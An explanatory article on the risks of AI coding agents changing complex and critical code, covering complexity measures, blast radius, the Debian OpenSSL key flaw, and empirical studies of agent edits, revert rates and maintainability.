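# AI coding agents and critical code: the risks of automated changes to complex code, and how teams restrict them

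## Coding agents, complex code and critical code paths

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase (all of a program's source files), edits files, runs commands and tests, and submits its edits with little step-by-step direction from a person. Earlier coding assistants mostly suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. An agent can start from a bug report and produce a finished set of edits, although some developers prefer to approve each action first.

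The risk of letting a coding agent change code depends partly on the code. Edits to complex code are more likely to contain mistakes because the code is hard to understand, and failures in critical code, such as code that takes payments or decides who may log in, do serious harm. Teams that use agents have to decide which parts of a codebase an agent may change and what checks those changes must pass before they reach users.

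### The life of a change

Programmers keep code in a repository, which stores every version of every file. In most teams, a programmer or an agent edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, rather than the live software. They save their edits in small units called commits, then submit them together to be merged into the shared version. This set of edits is called a change. GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, calls it a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff.

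Suppose an online shop lets customers pay in two instalments, but customers who return their goods are refunded only the first. Someone describes the fault in an issue and assigns it to an agent, which consists of a language model and a program that carries out the model's requests. The model receives the issue and any standing instructions in the repository's agent configuration file, such as how to build the software. It then requests an action, such as a search for the word "refund". The program runs the search and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) lists the usual actions: reading and writing files, searching code, building the software, running tests and using version control. The model works from what these actions return, so if the search misses a file containing a rule about refunds, the agent edits the code without that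 rule.

After several rounds, the agent has a patch that adds the second instalment to the refund. It runs the automated tests, small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the output with an expected value. One test simulates buying something for $100 in two instalments and returning it, then checks that the refund is $100. The old code failed this test because it refunded only $50, but the new code passes. The agent opens a pull request with a description of what it did, and the hosting platform runs all the tests again on a clean machine, a practice called continuous integration.

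Passing tests show that the code gives the right answer in the cases somebody thought to test. Refund code also has an invariant, a condition that must always hold, whether or not anyone wrote it down. In this case, the shop must never pay back more than the customer paid. The old code marked the first instalment as refunded, so a second click on the refund button had no effect. The agent's new code refunds the second instalment without marking it, so a second click refunds it again. All the tests still pass because none of them covers a second click.

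Next, a reviewer reads the changed lines, asks for corrections, and approves or rejects the change. For some files, only a code owner, a person or team responsible for those files, can give approval. Li and colleagues show a typical exchange, in which GitHub's Copilot agent took on an issue, wrote a patch and opened a pull request, then answered a human reviewer's comments with another commit and a reply. Their collection of 932,791 agent pull requests stops at August 1, 2025, when not every agent could respond to review comments. The shop's reviewer has a harder job than this exchange suggests, because review tools normally display only the changed lines and a few around them, and the fault in the refund code is a missing line.

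Merging adds the change to the shared version of the code, and release makes it available to users. Many teams release to a small share of users first and widen the release if error rates stay normal. Once customers start to collect double refunds, the shop has a production incident, a failure in the live system that affects users or operations. The team can revert the change by merging another one that undoes it. This restores the old code but does not bring back the money, and it would not recover customer records that a faulty data migration (the transfer of stored data to a new format or system) had overwritten. The revert rate, the share of merged changes that teams later undo, is a common measure of how well changes turn out.

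### How much code agents now write

Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, takes these numbers from GitHub's annual platform report. The number of pull requests started by agents rose about sixfold over the same six months, to 110 million. Their share grew roughly two and a half times, so the total number of pull requests must have more than doubled too.

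The 40% is a share of pull requests, which can hold one line or several thousand, and it includes only agents that GitHub could detect. Amplifying (2026), which publishes a daily index of coding agents, found visible signs of an agent in a much smaller share, 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests as of December 1, 2026. Differences in coverage probably explain much of the gap, since an agent's work can carry no public mark and GitHub's totals generally include private repositories (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft*, 2026).

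JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026. On average, they reported that agents had fully written about 47% of the code they produced for work in the previous month. These are self-reports, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112% because respondents chose from ranges. Scaled down to 100%, the agents' share is about 42%. Developers who mainly use C or C++ reported still writing 38% of their code by hand, compared with 27% overall. A good deal of the software in operating systems, cars and medical devices uses those languages, so agents may write a smaller share of critical code than the overall average suggests. However, JetBrains breaks its results down by language and region, not by what the code is for.

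*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) estimates the effects of AI coding tools from differences in when 718 firms adopted them. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Agents made coding more productive, but part of the gain never reached the firms' output because review had become the bottleneck. One possible reason for the extra review work is that agent-started pull requests are more likely to touch more than one file. Rojas reports GitHub figures of 87% for these pull requests and 79% for the rest. A team with too little time for review needs to know where a mistake is likely and where it would do serious harm.

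### Complexity and criticality

Complexity is how hard code is to understand. Code becomes complex through branching and nesting, dependencies not visible in the file itself, and age, when nobody remembers why it works as it does. Criticality is how much harm the code would cause if it failed. The usual examples of critical code are payments, login, encryption, data migration and safety functions. A critical code path is a route of execution through such code. When a customer presses "buy", the path runs from the button through the basket and the tax calculation to the card charge, and a fault in any function along the way can disrupt the sale.

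People easily confuse the two properties, since the oldest and most important systems in a company often have both. But code can have either one alone:

- The function that chooses the greeting on an internal dashboard is simple and not critical. If it breaks, a few employees read "Good morning" at night.
- The program that places the labels on an office floor map may be very complex, with hundreds of special cases for labels that overlap. Its worst failure is a label that nobody can read.
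- A check that a user is an administrator before the system deletes an account is critical, and it can be a single comparison. An edit that reverses the comparison lets every ordinary user delete accounts.
- The shop's refund calculation is critical and, after ten years of vouchers, currencies and part-payments, complex as well.

The expected cost of an edit is the chance that it introduces a fault multiplied by the cost of that fault. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

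| Code | Chance of a fault | Cost of a fault | Expected cost per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard greeting | 1% | $100 | $1 |
| Floor-map labels | 10% | $100 | $10 |
| Administrator check | 1% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Refund calculation | 10% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

Complex critical code is far riskier than the other code in the table, which is the reason to single it out for restrictions. The table probably understates the difference because it leaves out review. A reviewer who cannot follow the refund code is less likely to notice a fault in it, so more of its faults will reach customers.

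The expected cost of an edit to the simple administrator check is still a thousand times that of an edit to the complex floor map. A team that protected code based only on its complexity would protect the floor map and leave the administrator check exposed. If a stronger agent made mistakes in the refund calculation only 1% of the time, the expected cost of an edit there would drop to $10,000, the same as for the administrator check. Teams would then have less reason to treat complex code specially, but they would still have reason to protect critical code.

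### Measuring complexity

The best-known measure is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It treats a function as a graph. Each node is a block of statements that always run together, and each edge is a possible step from one block to the next. For a single function, with *E* edges and *N* nodes, the complexity *M* is

*M* = *E* − *N* + 2

The result is the number of linearly independent paths through the function, which is the size of the smallest set of paths from which one can build every other path by adding and subtracting edges. In simple cases, it equals the number of decisions plus one.

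Suppose a function has ten if-statements in a row, each of which runs an extra block of code when its condition is true. Each if-statement contributes two nodes, one for the test and one for the block, and the exit adds one more, so *N* is 21. Two edges leave each test and one leaves each block, so *E* is 30. The complexity is 30 − 21 + 2 = 11. If the conditions are independent, however, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible routes through the function. An eleventh if-statement would raise the complexity to 12 and double the routes to 2,048.

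Tests that cover a full set of independent paths can still miss faults caused by a combination of conditions. Eleven tests could cover such a set here, one in which every condition is false and ten in which a different single condition is true. If the function fails whenever the third and eighth conditions are both true, it fails on a quarter of the 1,024 routes, yet all eleven tests pass. The double refund is a fault of this type. Refunds in two instalments work, and so does a second click on an ordinary purchase, but the combination fails.

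Cyclomatic complexity does not measure nesting. Ten nested if-statements score 11, the same as ten in a row, although anyone who edits the innermost line has to keep all ten conditions in mind. It also does not measure anything outside the function, such as a setting in another file that has to change whenever the function does.

CodeHealth, a commercial score from the Swedish company CodeScene, covers more of what makes code hard to read. It rates a file from 1 to 10 on the number and severity of its "code smells", patterns that tend to signal poor design. Examples are deeply nested logic, duplicated code and the "God class", a unit of code that does far too many jobs. The tool looks for 25 such patterns in Python. According to Borg, Tornhill and colleagues in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), a file that scores 9 or more counts as healthy, one from 4 up to 9 gets a warning, and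 one below 4 is in the alert range. They cite their own earlier studies, in which CodeHealth matched human judgments of maintainability better than rival measures did and low-scoring files had more defects. Borg and Tornhill both work for CodeScene, so much of the evidence for the score comes from the company that sells it.

### Blast radius

Neither measure shows how critical a piece of code is. The administrator check would have a cyclomatic complexity of 2 and could be in a file with a perfect CodeHealth score. To judge how much harm a failure would do, engineers often start with the blast radius, which is how much of a system, and how many users, a faulty change can affect.

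The structure of the code gives a first estimate of how far a fault can spread. If 300 other files use a function, a fault in it can affect all of them. A fault in a leaf node, code that no other part of the codebase depends on, is unlikely to spread through the code. This estimate can be too low because programs also affect one another through shared databases and settings, and a search for a function's callers will not find those links. For example, a fault in a leaf node that deletes old customer records can break every program that reads them.

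Blast radius also depends on how a team releases a change. If the shop had released its new refund code to 1% of customers and watched the payouts for a day, the fault would have cost about a hundredth as much that day as it would have in a full release. The harm also depends on how badly a fault affects each person. A fault in a date-formatting function might put the wrong month on every page of a website and annoy a million people, while a fault in the dose calculation of one hospital's infusion pumps could reach a few dozen patients and kill some of them.

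## Why code that is hard to understand breaks when people edit it

Programmers spend about 60% of their time working out what existing code does, according to research cited in *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022). Complex code makes this work slow and unreliable, and a programmer who understands most of a function may edit it as if they understood all of it.

Even edits meant to repair code often go wrong. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes for bugs in released versions of Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes they sampled were incorrect and affected users. The people who wrote and reviewed the incorrect fixes usually did not know the code well enough, and 27% of these fixes came from someone who had never worked on the files before.

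### What the changed lines leave out

An unwritten invariant is easy to break because programmers can't see it in the code around their edit. Suppose the online shop's accounts must balance, so the code records two entries for every payment, one for the customer and one for the shop. A programmer adds a credit for late deliveries but records only the customer's entry. Customers receive their credit, but the accounts no longer balance. The reviewer sees one correct entry and will notice that the second is missing only if they already know the rule.

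Other edits break code in a file the programmer never opened. For example, the function that loads a customer's orders might sort them by date, and the code for monthly statements, in another file, might use the dates of the first and last orders as the start and end of the period. If someone removes the sort to speed up loading, the order page still works but the statements have the wrong dates. The statement code is not part of the change, so the reviewer does not see it. A search for every use of the function would find it, perhaps among hundreds of other results.

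Complex code also has branches that almost never run. The shop may have a special case for vouchers that expire between purchase and return. A wrong edit there can pass every test and do no harm until a customer returns something bought with such a voucher. Reviewers of nested code have to work out when a changed line runs, which may depend on conditions far above the lines they are shown. Mistakes in conditions are common. In *The Repeat Offenders*, Friesen, Morton-Salmon and colleagues (2025) read 265 Java methods (functions) that developers had fixed more than once and found that 58.5% had had bugs caused by wrong or missing conditions.

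Old code often contains a line that looks pointless. A shop's payment code might wait a fifth of a second before checking with the bank whether a payment succeeded, because years ago the bank's system returned out-of-date results if checked sooner. If the programmer who added the wait left no comment, the next programmer can't tell from the code why it is there. The tests pass without the wait because they use a simulated bank that always returns correct results. Reviewers tend to welcome shorter, faster code, and they have no record of the reason for the wait either.

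Timing bugs are even harder to see, because code does not show what else is running at the same time. Suppose a customer with a $50 gift card makes two $50 purchases at once. For each purchase, the program reads the balance, checks that it is high enough and writes the new balance. The result is correct only if one purchase finishes before the other starts. In 18 of the 20 possible orders of these six steps, both purchases read a balance of $50 and both go through. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which makes the second purchase wait for the first. An edit that moves the balance read to just before the lock brings the bug back, even though every line is still there and tests that make one purchase at a time still pass. Among the common types of bug that Yin and colleagues studied, those involving simultaneous operations were the hardest to fix, and 39% of the fixes were incorrect.

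### The Debian OpenSSL flaw

In 2006, a maintainer of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, removed two identical lines from Debian's copy of OpenSSL. OpenSSL is an encryption library that many servers use to create secret keys. Keys have to be unpredictable, so OpenSSL keeps a pool of random data. One function adds data to the pool, and another draws random numbers from it.

*Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) traces the edit to April 2006, when a Debian user reported warnings from Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory errors. OpenSSL was using uninitialized memory, which holds whatever an earlier operation left there. Such a warning usually points to a bug, but OpenSSL's developers had used this memory on purpose, as a possible extra source of randomness. Still, the warnings made it harder to notice warnings about real errors in programs that used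 OpenSSL.

The maintainer traced the warnings to two identical lines, `MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`, which mix the contents of a block of memory, `buf`, into the pool. Hudson (2008) explains the difference between them in *The actual change*, a message to Debian's OpenSSL mailing list. One was in the function that draws random numbers. It mixed in whatever the block held before the function filled it, which added little, and OpenSSL already had a setting that left this line out. The other was in the function that adds data to the pool. There the block held the random data that programs supplied, and without this line none of it reached the pool.

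The maintainer did not know what effect removing the lines would have, so he asked on OpenSSL's developer mailing list. Cox (2008) reproduces the exchange in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*. The maintainer quoted both lines but did not name the functions that contained them. Someone with an openssl.org address favored removing them if it helped with debugging, and a second person agreed. Cox suspects that nobody looked up the code, and that the context of one line made it easy to assume the other was unimportant too. A reader of his post objected that permission to remove lines for debugging does not extend to releasing the result to the public. Cox accepted that the replies could be read that way.

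With both lines gone, almost nothing in the pool varied except the process ID, the number Linux gives each running program. It ranged from 1 to 32,767, so the standard key-making program could produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size. According to the Debian Wiki, there were 98,301 possible random sequences, because three types of processor each had their own set. By comparison, a generator that starts from 128 unpredictable bits has 2¹²⁸ possible starting points, a 39-digit number. An attacker could compute all the weak keys in advance and then impersonate any server that used one. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) estimates that this computation would take hours to days.

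The first faulty version entered Debian on September 17, 2006, according to the security advisory *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), which Debian published almost 20 months later, on May 13, 2008. Ordinary tests were unlikely to find the flaw, because the numbers from any single run looked random and only a comparison of separate runs would reveal repeats. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is an account by an administrator who noticed in 2007 that more than half of a company's new virtual servers had the same identifying key. The fault vanished during the investigation, because every extra command changed the process ID, and the administrator replaced the duplicate keys and moved on.

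Hudson admitted that he too had missed the context when he first read the changed lines. Lefort (2008), in *something obvious*, thought the mistake was glaring, because the edit left `buf` with no real use in a function meant to add its contents to the pool. Both can be right, because a reviewer has a good chance of spotting this clue in the whole function but not in the changed lines alone.

Debian's corrected package stopped the creation of weak keys, but those already created remained in use, some of them on computers that had never run Debian. Weimer told users to replace every key created by the affected versions. They also had to treat any DSA-type key as unsafe if they had used it even once to sign or log in on an affected machine. Many websites needed new certificates. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months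 after the announcement, 30% of the servers that had been vulnerable on the fourth day were still vulnerable. Böck (2024), in *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, found the same weak keys in 855 of 355,055 published records for signing email, which allowed anyone to forge signed messages from the affected domains.

### Complexity and defects across many projects

*Code Red* is the best-known attempt to measure how much more often hard-to-read code fails. Tornhill and Borg collected 6 to 12 months of records on 30,737 files from 39 companies' codebases. For each file, they compared the CodeHealth score with the number of logged defects and the time developers took to resolve an issue. They counted a score of 8 or more as healthy, a lower threshold than the 9 CodeScene now uses. The times in the table are multiples of the time for healthy files.

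| CodeHealth category | Files | Defects per file | Average time per issue | Longest time per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (8 or more) | 27,352 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Warning (4 up to 8) | 3,035 | 0.94 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Alert (below 4) | 350 | 3.70 | 2.2 | 8.6 |

Files in the alert range had about 15 times as many defects as healthy files. This is a count per file, not per edit, and unhealthy files are probably longer and edited more often. If developers edited the alert files five times as often as the healthy ones, the alert files would have only three times as many defects per edit. Tornhill and Borg acknowledge that the direction of cause is uncertain, since repeated repairs may have made some of the files messy. All the companies were CodeScene users, and the authors kept their selection criteria confidential. Tornhill already worked for CodeScene, while Borg was still at a research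 institute and a university.

Friesen and colleagues, at the University of Manitoba, tested standard measures rather than a product of their own. They followed 691,610 methods from 92 open-source Java projects through their first five years, and identified bug fixes from words such as "bug" and "fix" in commit messages. Depending on how strictly they defined a bug fix, between 0.04% and 6.63% of the methods needed more than one. The middle definition identified 1,195 such methods, which had been longer, less readable and more complex from the start, with large differences on 13 of 14 measures. In a sample the researchers read, later edits to existing code had introduced more than 45% of the bugs.

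### Complexity or size

Long code has more room for faults, and it also tends to have more branches. Complexity scores may therefore predict faults only because they track size. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes the standard check, a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together after removing the effect of a third:

partial *r* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃) / √((1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²))

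Here *r*₁ is the correlation between complexity and faults, *r*₂ between complexity and size, and *r*₃ between size and faults. With invented values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.55, the partial correlation is only about 0.01, so complexity adds almost nothing to a line count as a predictor of faults. An older study by El Emam and colleagues, reviewed in the 2026 paper, found that most of a well-known set of object-oriented code measures were no longer associated with faults after controlling for size. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) reports the stronger view that size is the only measure that predicts how much maintenance code will need.

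The main reply is that the value of complexity measures depends on the unit of code. *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) reports that Landman and colleagues argued that these measures add little for whole files and classes but can be useful for single methods, and that several later studies supported this. Part of the reason may be that a file's total complexity rises with every function in it, so it is close to a count of functions. By contrast, one 40-line function can have a single decision while another has fifteen. The Manitoba results do not settle the matter, because the researchers compared each measure separately and did not hold size constant.

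In Tornhill and Borg's data, the time to resolve an issue had a correlation of only 0.13 with the number of lines added, but −0.58 with CodeHealth. This supports the score as a predictor of development time. They did not report the same check for defects, so size could still account for much of the 15-fold difference in defects.

A team that only wants to know which files need care can partly set aside the dispute over whether length or complexity is to blame, because long files deserve attention either way and lines are easy to count. The cause matters more to a team that wants to lower the risk. Splitting a long function into ten short ones gives each a better score, but it doesn't document any unwritten rule about the order in which they must run.

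### Predicting the next fault

Complex code has more faults on average, which supports giving it extra scrutiny, but the evidence does not let a team predict which piece of code will fail next. Friesen and colleagues trained five kinds of machine-learning model on their 14 measures and tested them on projects left out of the training. In about 90% of projects, the models caught at least half of the methods that later needed repeated fixes. But in about three-quarters of projects, more than three out of four of the methods they flagged were false alarms.

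Code with a good score also needs review. Multiplying the averages in *Code Red* by the number of files suggests that the alert files, about 1% of the total, had roughly 12% of the defects, while the healthy files had more than 60%. Some dangerous edits also leave a complexity score unchanged. Removing the important OpenSSL line did not change the function's cyclomatic complexity, because the line contained no decision.

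## What the evidence says about agents editing complex code

A coding agent can break an unwritten rule for the same reasons a programmer does. But a programmer who has spent years on the online shop may remember that the monthly statements depend on the order in which another function returns a customer's purchases. An agent usually starts a task without that knowledge and works only from what it is given or finds.

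Tasks that span several repositories show the effect of an agent's partial view of the code. When *CrossSWE* (2026) sorted failures on such tasks by main cause, the most common for all five models was a mismatch between repositories, such as incompatible interfaces. It accounted for 44.2% of the GPT model's failures and 41.2% of Claude's. In *WideSWE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol fixed at least one repository in 83% of tasks but often left another unfinished. In some of the benchmark's failed runs, the agent inspected a repository that needed a change and wrongly concluded that it did not need one.

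Comments and instruction files partly make up for an agent's missing memory, but they can also mislead it. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) points out that a one-line comment about keeping a function in sync with another file can change which files an agent touches. If a team has moved the logic elsewhere without updating the comment, the agent may edit the old file and leave the live one unchanged. A new employee could make the same mistake, but is more likely to have a colleague who knows about the move.

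Agents rely heavily on tests to check their edits and often write those tests themselves, so a misreading of the task can end up in both the code and its tests. One *WideSWE* task required two programs from the error-tracking service Sentry to exchange structured information about an error. The agent made both programs use only the error's name, as plain text. The tests it wrote also used plain text, so they could not expose the mistake.

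Agents also produce changes faster than people can study them. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) cites a company where AI tools roughly doubled the number of pull requests per engineer. Automated review overtook human review there, but the load on each remaining human reviewer still roughly doubled.

### The CodeHealth experiment

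Borg and colleagues tested whether code that is hard for people to read is also hard for AI to edit. They took 5,000 Python files from a public collection of programming contest solutions. Each file had 60 to 120 lines, contained at least one code smell and passed its contest tests. Half the files had a CodeHealth score of 9 or more, which counts as healthy, and half scored lower. Because the range of lengths was narrow, size could explain little of the difference between the two groups.

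The task was refactoring, which means improving the design of code without changing what it does. The researchers asked each model to make a file cleaner and easier to maintain, and gave it one attempt. They ran the contest tests and counted the refactoring as broken if any test failed. Five medium-sized models, small enough to run in the researchers' own data center, refactored all 5,000 files. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent running the same model, cost more to use and refactored only 1,000.

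| Model | Files | Tests still passed, healthy code | Tests still passed, unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 5,000 | 46.5% | 37.2% |
| Gemma | 5,000 | 55.7% | 40.6% |
| GLM | 5,000 | 60.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT (open-weight, 20 billion parameters) | 5,000 | 64.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen | 5,000 | 80.7% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,000 | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 | 96.2% | 94.8% |

All five medium-sized models broke healthy files significantly less often than unhealthy ones, by about 9 to 15 percentage points. The gaps for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code were 2.7 and 1.4 points, and neither was statistically significant.

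These two null results do not rule out an effect. Claude Code broke 19 healthy files and 26 unhealthy ones. Its failure rate was 27% lower on healthy code, close to the reductions of 15% to 31% for the medium-sized models, but with only 45 failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from 59% lower to 31% higher. Claude Code may handle unhealthy code as well as healthy code, or its failure rate may rise by the same proportion as the medium-sized models' rates, from a much lower base. In either case, the absolute gap is small, at most about 4 percentage points by the same interval. The expected harm from an edit depends on that absolute gap, so a team using Claude Code would have much less reason to treat these unhealthy files differently than a team using Gemma.

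Claude Code's results also reflect cautious editing. Many of its refactorings only renamed variables or tidied the layout, and most left the CodeHealth score unchanged. In 25% of cases, it raised the score of an unhealthy file without breaking a test, compared with 69% for Sonnet 4.5 on its own. However, the researchers had turned off the agent's ability to run commands, so it could not test its work as it normally would.

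Even for the medium-sized models, CodeHealth predicted poorly which files would break. Borg and colleagues trained simple decision trees on the score, the file's length and a measure of how predictable the code was to each model. They evaluated the trees by AUC, the probability that a tree ranks a randomly chosen broken file as riskier than a randomly chosen intact one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the five trees scored between 0.54 and 0.57. CodeHealth was the most useful of the three inputs, but a team that used it to decide which edits to block would block many good edits and allow many bad ones.

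The choice of files limits what the experiment can show about critical code. Contest programs are short, self-contained and written in a hurry to solve a puzzle. No other files depend on them, and they don't contain past design decisions that people have forgotten. Most of the unhealthy files were only mildly unhealthy, because scores clustered near the top of the scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.65 points. The results are therefore weak evidence about files in the alert range, where Tornhill and Borg had found the most defects. Two of the four authors work for CodeScene, though they reported the results that made its score look less useful.

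### Readable code and hidden rules in whole repositories

In *Triage*, Madeyski (2026) predicts that this pattern will extend to larger tasks, with cheaper models needing clean code and the strongest models doing about as well on messy code. The paper describes a test on 300 real bug reports but has no results yet.

Trivedi and Schmitt built six pairs of repositories. The two repositories in each pair had the same behavior, architecture and dependencies, but one had more readable code. For three pairs, AI agents made a clean repository messier by merging functions, duplicating logic and adding code that never runs. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy repository. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 runs.

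The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the 13 tasks that went through the most complex functions, the difference was 0.1 points. Both authors work for SonarSource, whose product detects such messy code, so the result runs against their employer's commercial interest. They wrote the tasks themselves and report results for only one model, having left out a weaker one that passed too few tests. Because both versions of a repository had the same dependencies, the comparison doesn't test what happens when a dependency is hidden.

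Messy code did take more work. On the cleaner versions, the agent processed about 7% fewer input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The difference in input tokens varied widely by task, from 47% fewer on the cleaner version to 44% more.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues found that agents also used more tokens in code review when the code was less healthy. They registered their hypothesis before analyzing the data, then ran four review agents and one repair agent on 465 agent-written pull requests from 246 repositories, using three different models. Each additional point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, after allowing for the number of changed lines. This adds up to 22% to 35% fewer tokens for a typical healthy pull request, at 9.7, than for a typical unhealthy one, at 2.8. The association disappeared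 once the researchers also allowed for file size, so long files could explain it, as they could explain much of the link between CodeHealth and human defects. Borg, of CodeScene, is also a co-author of this study. The agents took more steps on unhealthy code without leaving more comments, but the study did not check whether the comments were right, so it can't show whether agents miss more faults in complex code.

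Some very small edits are still hard for agents. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from Python projects. There were 55 bugs that no agent solved, and 12 of those needed changes to ten lines or fewer in a single file. Human annotators had estimated that each of the 12 would take less than an hour to fix.

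One of the 12 was in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a chart's resolution setting and stores the original value separately. When a program saved a chart, the library saved the doubled value, and loading the chart doubled it again. A setting of 200 became 400, then 800. The correct fix takes three lines, but writing it requires knowing that the original value exists and which of the two values belongs in the saved file.

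The best agent found the right file for all 12 unsolved bugs and edited it for ten of them. The correct fixes were about the same size as those for 25 small bugs that every agent solved. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute the failures to gaps in architectural reasoning and knowledge of the subject. The unsolved bugs also had more tests to satisfy on average, which may partly explain why agents failed on them. The agents date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may solve some of these bugs. On the same bug, agents that gathered more context before editing and ran more checks afterward succeeded more often.

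### Agents' changes on GitHub

Laboratory tests leave out reviewers and the choice of which tasks to give agents, so several researchers have studied what happened to agents' changes in real projects. Most used AIDev, the collection of agent pull requests from 2025, and only included projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks).

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from five agents. Projects merged 71% of them, but the rate ranged from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. Unmerged pull requests tended to be larger, touch more files and fail more automated checks. Each additional failed check was associated with 15% lower odds of merging.

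A rejection often has little to do with the code. In a sample of 600 rejected pull requests, the researchers found that 228 had closed without meaningful human review. Another 142 duplicated existing work, 99 failed automated builds or tests, and reviewers described only 34 as incorrect or incomplete. The merge rate is therefore a weak measure of how well agents write code, and an accepted change can still contain a fault.

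Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed agents' merged changes for 90 days and compared them with human changes from the same period. Revert rates varied much more among agents than between most agents and people. The rate was 11.5% for people and ranged from 6.1% for Codex to 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot fell between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to tell apart.

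These rates have several problems. People choose which tasks to give to which agent, so an agent with easier tasks will look better. The study detected reverts from commit messages in the most heavily edited file of each change, which misses rewrites that aren't labeled as reverts and may count reverts of someone else's change to that file. One project may also strongly influence Codex's result. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues found that a single repository supplied 39% of the merged agent changes in AIDev's five main languages, or about 7,600. The other four agents had only 6,010 merged changes combined, so Codex must have written many of that project's changes. Kraishan limited how many human changes any project could contribute, but kept all the agents' changes.

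A better-balanced study, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), compared 2,275 merged agent changes with the same number of human changes in popular Python projects. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human ones, or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. People in these projects used agents mainly for repetitive, well-defined work.

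None of the three studies reports separate results for agents on complex existing code. Their results are reassuring about the work people chose to give agents in 2025, but they don't show how agents would do on code that a cautious team kept for itself, such as a refund calculation.

### Building on an agent's earlier changes

A fault that reviewers miss stays in the code that the next agent edits. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models from eight providers on codebases that evolved over time and found that they had trouble preventing regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. Two other studies tried to separate the effect of the agent's earlier code from the difficulty of the later task.

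Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* that agents were usually less successful at fixing bugs in agent-written code than in human-written code. They deleted the contents of certain functions from real projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept the new versions that passed the project's existing tests but still contained a known bug. An agent then tried to fix the bug separately in the agent's version and the human original. The largest drop in success was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on a set of larger tasks, while GPT-5 did slightly better on the agent's version of the same tasks.

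Small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were the best predictors of the difference, while cyclomatic complexity and similar measures generally did not explain it. For example, an agent might rewrite a function to accept an empty postcode where the original reported an error. If no test covers that case, both versions pass, and the change matters only when a later edit relies on the old behavior.

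In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) arranged real changes from 50 Python projects into sequences of three tasks. For the second and third tasks, each agent started once from the human developers' code and once from its own earlier work. Across 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own work. When the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

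Most of the loss came from faults already in the code. In two-thirds of the cases, the agent's own code failed a test for an earlier task before the next task began, and the agent almost never fixed it. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared, and agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. The complexity of an agent's earlier changes did not predict which later tasks it would fail, but that analysis had only 36 failures to work with.

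Patel and colleagues found a disadvantage even in code that passes its tests, but Pan and colleagues did not. The difference may come from the tests. Pan and colleagues checked each earlier task with tests that the agents never saw, and so caught faults that a project's own tests might miss. In practice, a team has only the tests it has written. The projects in Pan and colleagues' study were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the median change was 17 lines, so the result may not hold for a large payment system.

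### Outages attributed to AI-written code

In a survey of 300 engineering leaders by Undo, a debugging company, 81% said that their organization had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). The survey was conducted in July and August 2026 at large American and British companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases. Undo benefits if companies worry about code they can't debug.

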